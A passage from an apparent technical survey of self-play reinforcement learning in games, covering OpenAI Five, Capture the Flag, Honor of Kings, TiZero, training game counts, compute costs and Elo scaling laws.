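Dota 2 changed during those ten months, and so did the network. More than twenty times, the developers used a set of techniques they called surgery to avoid restarting training after a change. The simplest case is a new input, such as a timer for an event in the game. If the new input's weights start at zero, the enlarged network makes exactly the same choices as the old one, and training then moves the weights away from zero if the input is useful. Doubling the size of the network's memory was harder. New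 memory units whose weights all started at zero would have stayed identical to one another, so the developers used small random weights instead.

Surgery saved time but left OpenAI Five somewhat weaker. After the main run, the developers trained a new agent from scratch with the final settings. It used about a fifth of the compute and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. That result alone is weak evidence that it was the better team, since a team has a one-in-four chance of winning both games against an equal opponent. In August 2018 the program had lost two of three games to the professional team Team Secret, and then both its games at The International, the yearly championship. (Li and colleagues mistakenly place the win over OG at that event.) From October 2018 it won all twelve of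 its listed games against professional teams, including the two against OG. That streak is stronger evidence, since an evenly matched team would win all twelve about once in 4,000 tries, although some of those games used preset or mirrored line-ups.

The program played a restricted form of Dota 2. Both sides had to choose from the 17 heroes it supported, out of the game's 117, and could not use items that let a player control several units at once. There are only 4,900,896 ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes, so the developers computed the program's estimated chance of winning for each one and searched the whole selection phase.

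### Capture the Flag: a different teammate every game

OpenAI Five's heroes trained only alongside copies of themselves, whereas DeepMind trained different agents together. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents, each with its own network, trained to play Capture the Flag in a version of the first-person shooter *Quake III Arena*. Two teams of two have five minutes to carry each other's flag home as many times as they can on a randomly generated map. Each agent sees only its own view of the screen and can't send messages.

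For every training game, the program picked one agent, added three others, favoring those of similar skill, and split the four at random into two teams. An agent that the first would beat two times in three was about 60% as likely to be added as one of equal skill. A teammate in one game could be an opponent in the next, so no agent could rely on its partner having the same habits.

The rewards also evolved. The game records 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing a teammate score. *Quake* itself awards 6 points for capturing a flag and 5 when a teammate does, which amounts to a high team spirit fixed by hand. In DeepMind's system, each agent had its own point values for these events, which started out random. From time to time, if an agent would probably lose to another, it copied the other's network, point values and training settings, then changed a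 few of them at random. Agents learned from the points, but which point values survived depended only on winning. Early values gave many points for picking up the enemy flag. Later ones gave fewer for that and about twice as many for tagging opponents.

To measure cooperation, Jaderberg and colleagues removed the opponents and counted how many flags a pair of identical agents collected in one match:

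| Pair | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Scripted bots | 14 |
| Self-play, with *Quake*'s points | 9 |
| Population, with *Quake*'s points | 14 |
| Population, with evolved points | 23 |
| The same, with a memory that works at two speeds | 37 |

The self-play agent did worst even though its partner was a copy of itself, the same partner it had trained with. The count also reflects how well each agent navigates a new map, so not all of the difference comes from teamwork.

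In a tournament with 40 experienced players, pairs of the full agents captured 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The only humans who beat two agents had an agent as their teammate, and they won 5% of those games. Two professional game testers who could talk to each other won consistently after six hours on a single map, by learning the agents' usual routes. On new maps they won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice. The agents had faster reactions and hit 80% of their targets, compared with 48% for humans. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about human level, the agents still won more often than humans did.

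### Honor of Kings: too many line-ups to practise

Every hero in a game like Dota 2 plays differently, so the number of possible line-ups matters a great deal. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Tencent researchers handled 40 heroes in Honor of Kings, a five-a-side game of the same genre. Forty heroes allow about 214 billion line-ups, more than 40,000 times as many as the 17 heroes used by OpenAI Five.

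Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harder a larger pool of heroes makes training. Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. The Tencent researchers point out that when OpenAI tried to extend its main program to 25 heroes, training became unacceptably slow and play got worse. Both can be true if a large pool slows early training only a little but makes expert play much harder to reach, as Tencent's own experiments suggest.

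Their solution was to train in three stages:

1. They divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a small network on each group. Every game in a group used the same two teams, which human match records showed to be evenly balanced.
2. They trained one larger network to imitate all four, matching both their move probabilities and their value estimates. The larger network played the games itself, so it learned what its teachers would do in the positions it actually reached.
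3. They continued training that network by self-play with line-ups drawn at random from all 40 heroes.

With 20 heroes, the staged method took 144 hours, and using random line-ups from the start took 192. With 40 heroes, the staged method took 336 hours. Random line-ups were still about 400 Elo points short after 480 hours, when the comparison ended.

The researchers also split the value estimate into five parts, for gathering resources, kills and deaths, damage, attacking buildings and winning. During training, the estimate used information about enemies that the players couldn't see. Both changes raised the program's rating compared with using OpenAI Five's kind of estimate.

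The 40-hero program won 40 of its 42 matches against professional teams between February and April 2020. The researchers encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different strategies. In May it played 642,047 matches against top-ranked members of the public and won 97.7% of them. These results are much better evidence of strength than two games against OG, although the 40 heroes are still fewer than half of those in the game.

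### Football with ten learning players

In football, it is even harder to tell how much each player contributed to a result, because goals are rare and most players are far from the ball. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained ten outfield players in Google Research Football, a simulated eleven-a-side game, without learning from recorded matches.

Like the Generals.io agent, TiZero began with easier starting positions, with the players and ball close to the opponents' goal. Its first opponents were also weak. As the team improved, it moved up through ten levels of difficulty, each time facing a copy of itself from the level before. It then played full matches, at first mostly against its latest saved version and later against past versions chosen from a pool according to their strength.

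TiZero also changed PPO to limit how much the team's combined behavior can change in one update. PPO compares the probability of each chosen action before and after the update and stops rewarding changes beyond a limit, often 20%. The standard team version applies that limit to each player separately. If all ten players make their chosen action 10% more likely, each is within the limit, but the probability of that combination of ten actions rises by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Each player's teammates now behave very differently. TiZero multiplies the ten ratios together and applies the limit to the product. With a limit of 20%, ten players who all change equally can each change by only about 1.8% before the rule stops rewarding further change.

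After about 40 days of training, TiZero had win rates more than 30% higher than those of earlier programs. It also ranked first on a public platform for football programs in October 2022. Its players passed more often and set up more goals for each other than those of earlier programs. Lin and colleagues compared it only with other programs, so it isn't clear how it would do against skilled human teams.

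### What was learned and what was written by hand

All four systems relied on some hand-written parts:

| System | Set by hand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | The rewards for events; the order of buying items and improving abilities; which items to carry; the courier that delivers them |
| Capture the Flag | The list of 13 events that can earn points |
| Honor of Kings | The rewards for events; the balanced teams for the first stage |
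| TiZero | The goalkeeper; the ten levels of difficulty; some extra rewards |

None of these parts specifies when to attack together or whom to help. But event rewards might produce teamwork indirectly, so Berner and colleagues trained a small version of OpenAI Five whose only reward was for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly, but it consistently beat a scripted bot that could defeat beginners. It played the opening poorly but coordinated its fights later in the game. In a similar test in Capture the Flag, agents trained by self-play on the final result alone learned nothing.

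OpenAI's developers once tried to impose teamwork. Early versions of the program tended to keep all five heroes together on one path, which won fights but gave up the gold available elsewhere. The developers assigned heroes to areas of the map and penalised them for leaving. Training without this rule in a later test made little difference.

There is also some evidence of shared plans inside the network. The developers trained small add-on networks to predict, from each hero's memory, whether that hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, these networks predicted that all five heroes would join several attacks, and all five did. For a few other attacks, they predicted that one or two heroes would stay out, and in the replay those heroes were busy elsewhere. This evidence comes from a single game, but it would be hard to explain if each hero were only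 reacting to whatever was nearest.

Human teams in Honor of Kings usually send particular types of hero down each of the three paths at the start, but Tencent's program seldom did. A professional coach reported that his team gained slightly more gold and experience in some phases of the game after copying parts of the program's style.

Learned teamwork can depend on having the right teammates. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) tests this in a game where each team has five different types of character. It replaces one member of the winning team with an agent of the same type that learned by another method. In 24 of 25 cases the team did worse, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, and with four of the replacements it lost more often than it won. The replacements came from methods that had finished behind the winner, so some of the drop may be due to weaker play. But the farther a replacement stood from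 its teammates, the worse the team did, and the other four didn't adjust. This suggests that the original team had learned where each member would be.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem among rival racers that must avoid crashing into one another. Agents that had trained together raced well together, but when each one raced against copies of itself, only about 60% of the racers finished. Agents trained against past versions of themselves finished about 90% of the time in races of four. Agents trained in a league performed best when races had more racers than they had seen in training.

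Researchers have also used team self-play to train robots. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) cites football between two-legged robots (2024) and volleyball between teams of drones (2025) as results of competitive training, though the football was one against one. The simple method that worked so well for Generals.io has not yet been tested on teams. Straka and colleagues released a simulator that supports two-against-two games but left training in them to future work.

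## How many games has strong play taken?

Among programs that reached expert level or better, known totals range from 1.5 million to about 5.5 billion games, a factor of more than 3,000. Playing more games doesn't reliably make a program stronger. For example, the stronger of two Stratego programs played about a thirtieth as many games as the weaker one.

| Program | Game | Complete games | Source of the total | Level reached |
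|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 (early 1990s) | Backgammon | 1.5 million | Developer's count | Lost by 1 point over 40 games to a former world champion |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run (2017) | Go | 4.9 million | Developers' count | Won all 100 games against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | Go | 29 million | Developers' count | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
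| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess | 20 million to overtake Stockfish, 44 million in all | Second-hand count | Beat the computer champion |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | Very roughly 200 million to 1 billion | Estimate | Beat the world champions |
| OpenAI Five rerun (2019) | Dota 2 | Very roughly 60 to 125 million | Estimate | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |
| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | 5.5 billion | Training steps × games per step | Third on the Gravon website |
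| Ataraxos (2025) | Stratego | 163 million | Developers' count | Beat a four-time world champion 15–1, with 4 draws |
| Generals.io agent (2026) | Generals.io | About 55 million | Estimate | Beat the two highest-rated humans |
| QZero (2026) | Go | No total published | – | 5 dan online, a strong amateur rank |

Strong play took 1.5 million games in backgammon. In Go and chess, where the programs searched before every training move, it took between 4.9 million and 44 million. Two-player games with hidden information took between 55 million and 5.5 billion, and the team game Dota 2 took somewhere between 60 million and 1 billion. Each range comes from one to three programs, so it shows how many games developers used, not how many the game requires. Some weaker programs used fewer games, such as Patwa's Big 2 program, which used 320,000.

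### Working out the totals

Only some developers publish a count of games, as AlphaGo Zero's did in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Others publish figures that readers can multiply to get the count.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* lists 7.21 million training steps for DeepNash with 768 games in each, which multiplies to 5.54 billion games. If training used some games more than once, DeepNash played fewer than that. Sokota and colleagues put Ataraxos's 163 million games at about a thirtieth of DeepNash's total, which implies about 4.9 billion, but they may have based their estimate on the same multiplication.

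**Generals.io.** The agent trained on an estimated 55 million games. In each training round, four GPUs each ran 512 games in parallel for 512 turns, or about 1.05 million turns in total. The deployed version came from round 38,000, after about 40 billion turns, and Straka and colleagues report that the agent's games against itself last about 730 turns on average. The estimate is rough because games early in training, when the two generals started close together, probably had a different length.

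Straka's own account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports 260 billion timesteps. The settings in the paper give 40 billion turns, or 80 billion decisions counting both players, and the account doesn't explain the difference.

**OpenAI Five.** Berner and colleagues record about 220,000 training iterations by 5 April 2019, eight days before the match against OG. Each iteration had 32 updates to the network, and each update used a batch of 1 to 3 million time steps. The estimate then goes as follows:

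1. 220,000 iterations of 32 updates make about 7 million updates.
2. At 1 to 3 million time steps each, the updates used 7 to 21 trillion time steps.
3. A game lasts about 20,000 time steps, so this is 350 million to 1.05 billion games.
4. If both teams' play went into training, each game supplied twice as many time steps, and the number of games halves.

The result is between 200 million and 1 billion games. As a check, Berner and colleagues also report batches of about 2 million frames every two seconds and 180 days of training. That comes to about 16 trillion frames, which is within the range in step 2.

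OpenAI Five is often said to have played for 45,000 years. If that is game time, it amounts to about 526 million games at 45 minutes each, which fits the estimate above. If it is the combined time of all ten heroes, it amounts to only 53 million games, too few to supply even 7 trillion time steps. The first reading is therefore more likely.

OpenAI trained a second agent, the rerun, from scratch with the final settings for two months, using batches of about 983,000 time steps. Its system completed roughly one iteration a minute, which suggests about 2.5 trillion time steps and 60 to 125 million games.

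*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero had played about 20 million chess games after four hours of training and 44 million after nine. The larger number covers the whole run, although the source gives it as the number AlphaZero needed to beat Stockfish. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The same share of 44 million games is about 19 million, close to the four-hour figure.

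**QZero.** Liu and Wang don't say how many games QZero played, but their settings imply a rough minimum for part of the training. QZero's store initially held up to 300 million moves, and games were capped at 722 moves. Filling the store once would take at least 415,000 games, or about 2 million at a more typical 150 moves per game. Its contents may have been replaced many times during the five months of training.

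The length of a training run, such as AlphaStar's 44 days, doesn't convert into games without knowing how fast the machines played.

### What a game count leaves out

A game of chess between two copies of AlphaZero took far more computation than a game between two copies of the Generals.io agent. Each of AlphaZero's 800 simulations per training move usually meant one more evaluation of a position by the network. The agents for Stratego, Generals.io and Dota 2 chose their training moves directly from the network. Counting the network's evaluations during play changes the order of the table:

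| Program | Games | Length of a game | Network evaluations during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io agent | 55 million | 730 turns, two players | 80 billion |
| Ataraxos | 163 million | 1,280 moves | 208 billion |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 80 moves | Up to 2.8 trillion |
| OpenAI Five | 200 million to 1 billion | 20,000 steps for each of ten heroes | 40 to 200 trillion |

AlphaZero played about a quarter as many games as Ataraxos but evaluated up to 13 times as many positions. That estimate assumes chess games of typical human length and no savings from reusing parts of the search. The networks differ in size, from about 15 million weights for the Generals.io agent to 159 million for OpenAI Five, so the gap in computation between those two agents is larger than the table shows.

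Game counts are also hard to compare because games differ in length. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games contain about 3.5 billion moves, and the same number of time steps would fill only 176,000 games of Dota 2. Counting environment steps corrects for this, but developers define a step differently even for the same game. In Stratego, Ataraxos took 208 billion steps over 163 million games, or about 1,280 per game. DeepNash splits every move into two actions, choosing a piece and then a square, and each player also takes 40 actions to set up, so a game with 1,000 moves counts as 2,080 actions.

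A network does not necessarily learn from every position it plays. The Generals.io agent discarded three quarters of its 80 billion decisions and trained on the other 20 billion. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion in total. On average, it used each chess position slightly less than once.

#### Who decides when to stop

The reported number of games usually depends on when the developers stopped training, which can be long after the program reached the level that made it famous, or before it had finished improving. AlphaZero passed its reference opponent after 43% of its training steps in chess, 16% in shogi and 24% in Go, but trained for 700,000 steps in each game. OpenAI stopped the rerun once it had clearly beaten the original, although the rerun's rating was still rising. QZero was also still improving when Liu and Wang measured it.

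Ataraxos trained with a step size and a penalty for straying from random play, both of which shrank on a schedule planned for the whole run. Its strength halfway through is therefore a poor guide to what a run planned to be half as long would achieve. The shorter run might do better, because it would finish weakening the penalty.

#### Experiments that don't appear in the total

Most published totals describe one successful run, but Straka and colleagues also report the compute used for their other experiments. Their final agent took 672 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the roughly 3,550 used for all the experiments in the paper. The larger figure still excludes the runs they did during development.

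OpenAI Five's training run is harder to separate from its preparation. Its developers used a technique called surgery to keep training the existing agent instead of starting over, so the total includes earlier mistakes. The 180 days of training took ten calendar months because the developers restarted training and returned to earlier versions. For this reason, Berner and colleagues advise taking their compute figure "with a large grain of salt".

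The rerun's total has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the ten months that the developers had spent finding the final settings. It is a good estimate of the training needed to repeat the work, but it underestimates the training needed to do it the first time.

### Machine time and cost

Where developers report the number of chips and the training time, multiplying the two gives chip-hours:

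| Program | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Chip-seconds per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs for playing and 64 for training, 9 hours | 45,600 | 3.7 |
| Ataraxos | 16 H100 GPUs, 1 week | 2,700 | 0.06 |
| Generals.io agent | 4 H200 GPUs, 1 week | 672 | 0.04 |
| QZero | 7 RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, 5 months | About 25,000 | Unknown |

Chip-hours are only a rough guide to computation because the chips come from different generations. An H200 does far more work in an hour than an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card for gamers. QZero's 25,000 hours on the 2080 Ti were much less computation than 25,000 hours on an H200 would be.

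AlphaZero's training time also varied with the game, which is one reason no single compute figure describes it. In Go, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 165,000 steps and eight hours of training. At that pace, all 700,000 steps would take about 34 hours, or 170,000 chip-hours for self-play alone. That is almost four times the chess figure for the same number of steps.

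OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

- OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days when it beat OG, about 6.7 × 10²² operations. By the time the developers switched it off nine days later, the total was 820 ± 50.
- The rerun used 150 ± 5, about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

These figures cover only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost of the run. Choosing moves during the games took another 30%, running Dota 2 on ordinary processors took 30%, and overheads took the remaining 10%. A total that included playing the games would therefore be considerably higher than 770.

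Training on Dota 2 took a lot of compute partly because OpenAI had to run the real game. Straka and colleagues wrote their own simulator, which runs on a GPU at up to 42.8 million turns a second. At that speed, one GPU could play all 40 billion turns of training in about 16 minutes if choosing moves took no time. Almost all of the agent's 672 GPU-hours were therefore spent on the neural network.

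Dollar figures are scarcer. Sokota and colleagues say that training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, including the network that guesses hidden pieces, which took another four days on 4 GPUs. They estimate that the main run used about 1/500 of DeepNash's compute cost, 1/30 of its games and 1/100 of its training examples. Multiplying a few thousand dollars by 500 gives well over a million for DeepNash, which fits their description of earlier work on Stratego as costing millions. The estimates also imply that Ataraxos's compute cost per game was about 1/17 of DeepNash's. A faster simulator and a more efficient program both contributed to that difference, so it doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

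### Compared with a human lifetime

A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would finish 146,000 games, which is more than almost anyone plays. TD-Gammon's 1.5 million games equal about ten such lifetimes. AlphaZero played about 140 lifetimes of chess before it overtook Stockfish. In Stratego, Ataraxos played about 1,100 lifetimes and DeepNash played 38,000.

People can play even fewer practice games when each game takes longer. Ten games of Dota 2 take seven and a half hours, and a person who played ten a day for ten years would play 36,500. By the estimate above, OpenAI Five played between 5,000 and 27,000 times as many.

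Among the ten highest-rated players on the Generals.io ladder, the most active one other than the agent played 403 ranked games in two months. At that rate, ten years of play would come to about 24,000 games, while the agent trained on roughly 55 million. Its training took one week, but would have taken about 630 years without a break at the game's normal speed of two turns a second.

These ratios don't show that people learn thousands of times more efficiently. A new player already knows how to plan, recognises an enemy and can read a rulebook, whereas the network starts with random weights. Good players also learn by studying other people's games, which their own game counts leave out.

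Straka's first Generals.io agent began by imitating 16,320 games involving strong players, about as many as the active player above would play in seven years. That put it around 150th on the ladder. It reached the top 25 after self-play with extra rewards and a pool of opponents, which brought its total experience to about 143 million samples. The later agent, which learned from no human games, took first place after 80 billion decisions, more than 500 times the first agent's experience. The two agents also used different networks and training methods, so the improvement can't be attributed to experience alone.

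## How much strength does more play and more compute buy?

In the board games researchers have measured, ten times as much training compute adds a roughly constant number of Elo points, about 220 in Connect Four and about 510 in Hex, until play is nearly perfect. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes ten times as much compute as the last.

### The shape of a learning curve

A program's rating climbs steeply over time and then flattens. Part of the early steepness comes from the rating scale. On OpenAI Five's TrueSkill scale, a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. Berner and colleagues suggest that consistently beating a bad player is easier to learn than consistently beating a good one, so a beginner gains points quickly.

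Playing strength plotted against the logarithm of compute usually follows a stretched S. The program plays almost at random at first, then improves in a nearly straight line, and finally levels off. The upper limit may be perfect play, or it may come from the network or the training method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program that levelled off far short of perfect chess after about two and a half days and 3.25 million games. Braun expects more training with the same recipe to add only tens of Elo points.

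Strength can also jump within a single run. OpenAI Five's curve bends upward at around 600 petaflop/s-days, about three quarters of the way to the match against OG. Around then, the developers gave the program control of a new action, buying a dead hero back into the game, and moved to a new version of Dota 2. Some of the bend comes from the measurement, because the developers rated every saved version under the final rules, which the earlier versions had never trained on. AlphaGo Zero also improved in bursts followed by plateaus, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

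### Rating a program against outsiders

Matches among a program's own versions can overstate its progress, even when the versions don't beat each other in a cycle. Each new version trains on games against recent copies of itself, so it learns to exploit the particular mistakes those copies make. Suppose each of ten successive versions scores 60% against the one before, a gain of about 70 Elo points each time and 700 in all. If 20 of every 70 points came from exploiting mistakes that only this family of programs makes, the gain against an outside opponent would be 500 points.

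Developers guard against this by testing against other programs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) rates the Go program KataGo against Leela Zero and ELF. Braun used the chess program Stockfish 13, limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The rating can still vary with the opponent. With 100 searches per move, Braun's program rated 2,328 against one level of Stockfish and 2,456 against a stronger level.

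### Hex: compute, board size and rating

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex to test whether low-compute experiments on a small game could predict the results of high-compute experiments on a larger one. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The board can be any size, which makes the game easy to scale.

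Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. The runs produced 2,800 saved versions, and each pair played 1,024 games. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones set perfect play at 0 Elo, and weaker play rates below zero. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours.

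For each board, Jones took the best rating that any program reached with a given amount of compute. One formula fits the rising part of all seven curves:

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · n − 4,400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and n is the length of the board's side. The rating can't rise above 0 or fall below the level of random play, which the fit puts at 570 − 270n.

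On a 9×9 board, 430 × 9 is 3,870, so the formula becomes 510 · log₁₀(C) − 8,270. With 10¹⁵ operations, that gives 7,650 − 8,270 = −620, a score of about 2.7% against a perfect player. The same calculation for two boards gives:

| Training operations | 7×7: Elo | 7×7: score against perfect play | 9×9: Elo | 9×9: score against perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | −780 | 1.1% | −1,640 | 0.008% |
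| 10¹⁴ | −270 | 17% | −1,130 | 0.15% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0 | 50% | −620 | 2.7% |
| 10¹⁶ | 0 | 50% | −110 | 35% |

Perfect play takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations on the 7×7 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on the 9×9 board, which is about seven times as many for each extra row and column. On one gaming graphics card, the fastest 9×9 program came within 50 points of perfect play in just under three hours.

The 9×9 columns show why a steady rise in Elo can look like no progress for a long time and then a sudden breakthrough. Going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations adds as many Elo points as going from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, but only the second step makes much difference to the score against a perfect player. Once a program is far ahead of its opponents, further Elo gains again make little difference to its results. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chess engine's rating may keep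 rising with compute, even though any budget smartphone can already beat a world champion.

In the rising part of the curve, doubling compute adds about 154 Elo points, enough to score 71% against a program with half the compute. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence, and the fitted slope is somewhat steeper than the contest predicts.

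### Training longer or thinking longer

A program can also gain strength by searching more before each move. For the 9×9 board, Jones fitted the exchange rate between the two:

log₁₀(T) = −1.2 · log₁₀(C) + 0.004 · Elo + 29,

where T is the number of operations spent on each move during play. Suppose the goal is a rating of −500. After 10¹⁵ operations of training, the formula gives 29 − 18 − 2 = 9, so each move needs 10⁹ operations. After 10¹⁶, it gives 7.8, or about 6 × 10⁷ operations per move. Ten times the training replaces about fifteen-sixteenths of the search. The exchange stops when the search has shrunk to a single position.

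The extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves a little under 10⁹ per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 10 million moves. More search is therefore the better choice for a program that will play one championship match, and more training for one that will play millions of games. Search takes much less compute for a single move because it only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

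How much search adds depends on the game and on how much the program already does. Braun measured the same chess network with increasing amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The two largest searches examined several lines in parallel, which can make a search less accurate, so the falling gains aren't due to depth alone. In Go, by contrast, KataGo's gains hardly shrank over the range tested. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo was about 325 points stronger than its network alone with 8 simulations per move and about 1,762 points stronger with 512, a gain of roughly 800 points for each tenfold increase in search. Weak and strong KataGo networks gained similar amounts.

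### How large the network should be

Neumann and Gros (2022) ran a similar study, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They trained AlphaZero programs with networks of many sizes, repeating each run six times.

They reported playing strength, written γ, instead of Elo. A player of strength γ₁ scores γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂) against a player of strength γ₂, and Elo is 400 · log₁₀(γ). A straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute is therefore a power law in strength:

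γ ∝ C^α.

The exponent α was 0.55 in both games. This means that ten times the compute adds 220 Elo points (400 × 0.55), and a program with twice its opponent's compute scores 59%. Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is different. The cause could be the game itself, or that Jones made networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros only made them wider.

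When compute was plentiful, strength grew as a power of the number of weights in the network, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Combined with the compute exponent of 0.55, this means the best network size for a given amount of compute C grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 4.2 times as large. Each evaluation then takes about 4.2 times as much compute, so the program can evaluate only about 2.4 times as many positions. Using all the extra compute to play more games with the same network would produce a weaker program.

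Under this rule, training should also stop well before the curve flattens, because by then a larger network would use the compute better. Neumann and Gros note that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained through long stretches with little improvement. If the law carried over to Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better for the same training compute. That is a big extrapolation from small games and simple networks to much larger games and a different network design.

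Braun's chess run is only a weak test of whether larger networks play better. The larger network matched the smaller one but didn't clearly beat it. However, it was only about 1.6 times as large by the usual estimate of compute, and its training was short. A larger network is also slower, so it can search fewer positions in the same thinking time. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four programs equal compute per move, the largest networks stopped gaining from their size.

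### When larger networks play worse

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tried to explain these power laws by how often each position occurs. They ranked the positions in AlphaZero's games from most to least common and found that the frequency of the nth most common position was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.8 to 1/n. With an exponent of 1, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the first. Even random play produces roughly this pattern, because games start from the same position and then branch out.

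In Connect Four, the networks' value estimates were most accurate for the most common positions. These are mostly openings, which are the hardest to solve by calculation. This fits a theory from research on language models, in which networks learn common tasks first and larger networks also learn rarer ones. When the researchers changed how randomly the trained programs chose their moves, the frequencies of positions and the exponent for network size changed together.

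Bigger networks eventually got worse in two other games, checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Captures empty the board in both, so many games pass through the same few endings, which are among the most common positions. In Oware, the larger networks evaluated endings better and openings worse. The largest one learned to evaluate openings, then partly lost that ability. The improvement in endings doesn't make up for the decline in openings, because even a search with no guidance can solve most simple endings.

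Neumann and Gros suspect that endings crowd out openings because the result of an ending hardly changes during training, while the value of an opening shifts as the program improves. This explanation is incomplete, since removing late positions from the training data didn't fix the problem. Perfect play doesn't explain the problem either, because Oware programs trained with other settings were stronger.

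### Checking the forecasts at larger scale

The most careful recent test uses single-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploring and fighting through dungeons. To compute Elo ratings, they compared every pair of agents on the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

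They fitted a line to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations. Its slope was 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, close to the 220 in Connect Four and Pentago. They then trained larger agents and compared the results with the forecasts:

| Game | Training operations | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
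| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The Elo forecasts were within 45 points at ten times the largest fitted budget and about 80 points too high at a hundred times. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in budget added only 98 points, less than half the predicted gain, so the curve may already have been flattening. Forecasts of the raw game score were much worse than the Elo forecasts.

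In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Around 3 × 10¹⁴, the agents were giving up fighting in order to enter the dungeon. Replacing one skill with another takes less network capacity than adding a skill, and the smaller network trained on more gameplay for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may be no single scaling law for every game.

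### OpenAI Five's batch-size test

A larger budget can also be used to play more games at once, which gives each network update a larger batch of time steps. In small-scale experiments lasting about a week, OpenAI measured how many rounds of updates training needed at each batch size to reach a fixed TrueSkill rating.

A batch of 983,000 time steps reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as a batch of 123,000. Perfect scaling would have made it eight times as fast. The larger batch used eight times as much data per round for about 40% as many rounds, so it needed about 3.2 times as many games.

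OpenAI Five's rerun used the larger batch and took two months and, by the earlier estimate, 60 to 125 million games. If the same ratio held throughout, the smaller batch would have needed only about 19 to 39 million games but five months. The ratio probably didn't hold, because the speedup seemed to increase with skill. At a speedup of four, the larger batch would use only twice as many games as the smaller one. Berner and colleagues also used the same learning rate and other settings for every batch size, and tuning them separately might have changed the result.

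### What the curves can forecast for a new game

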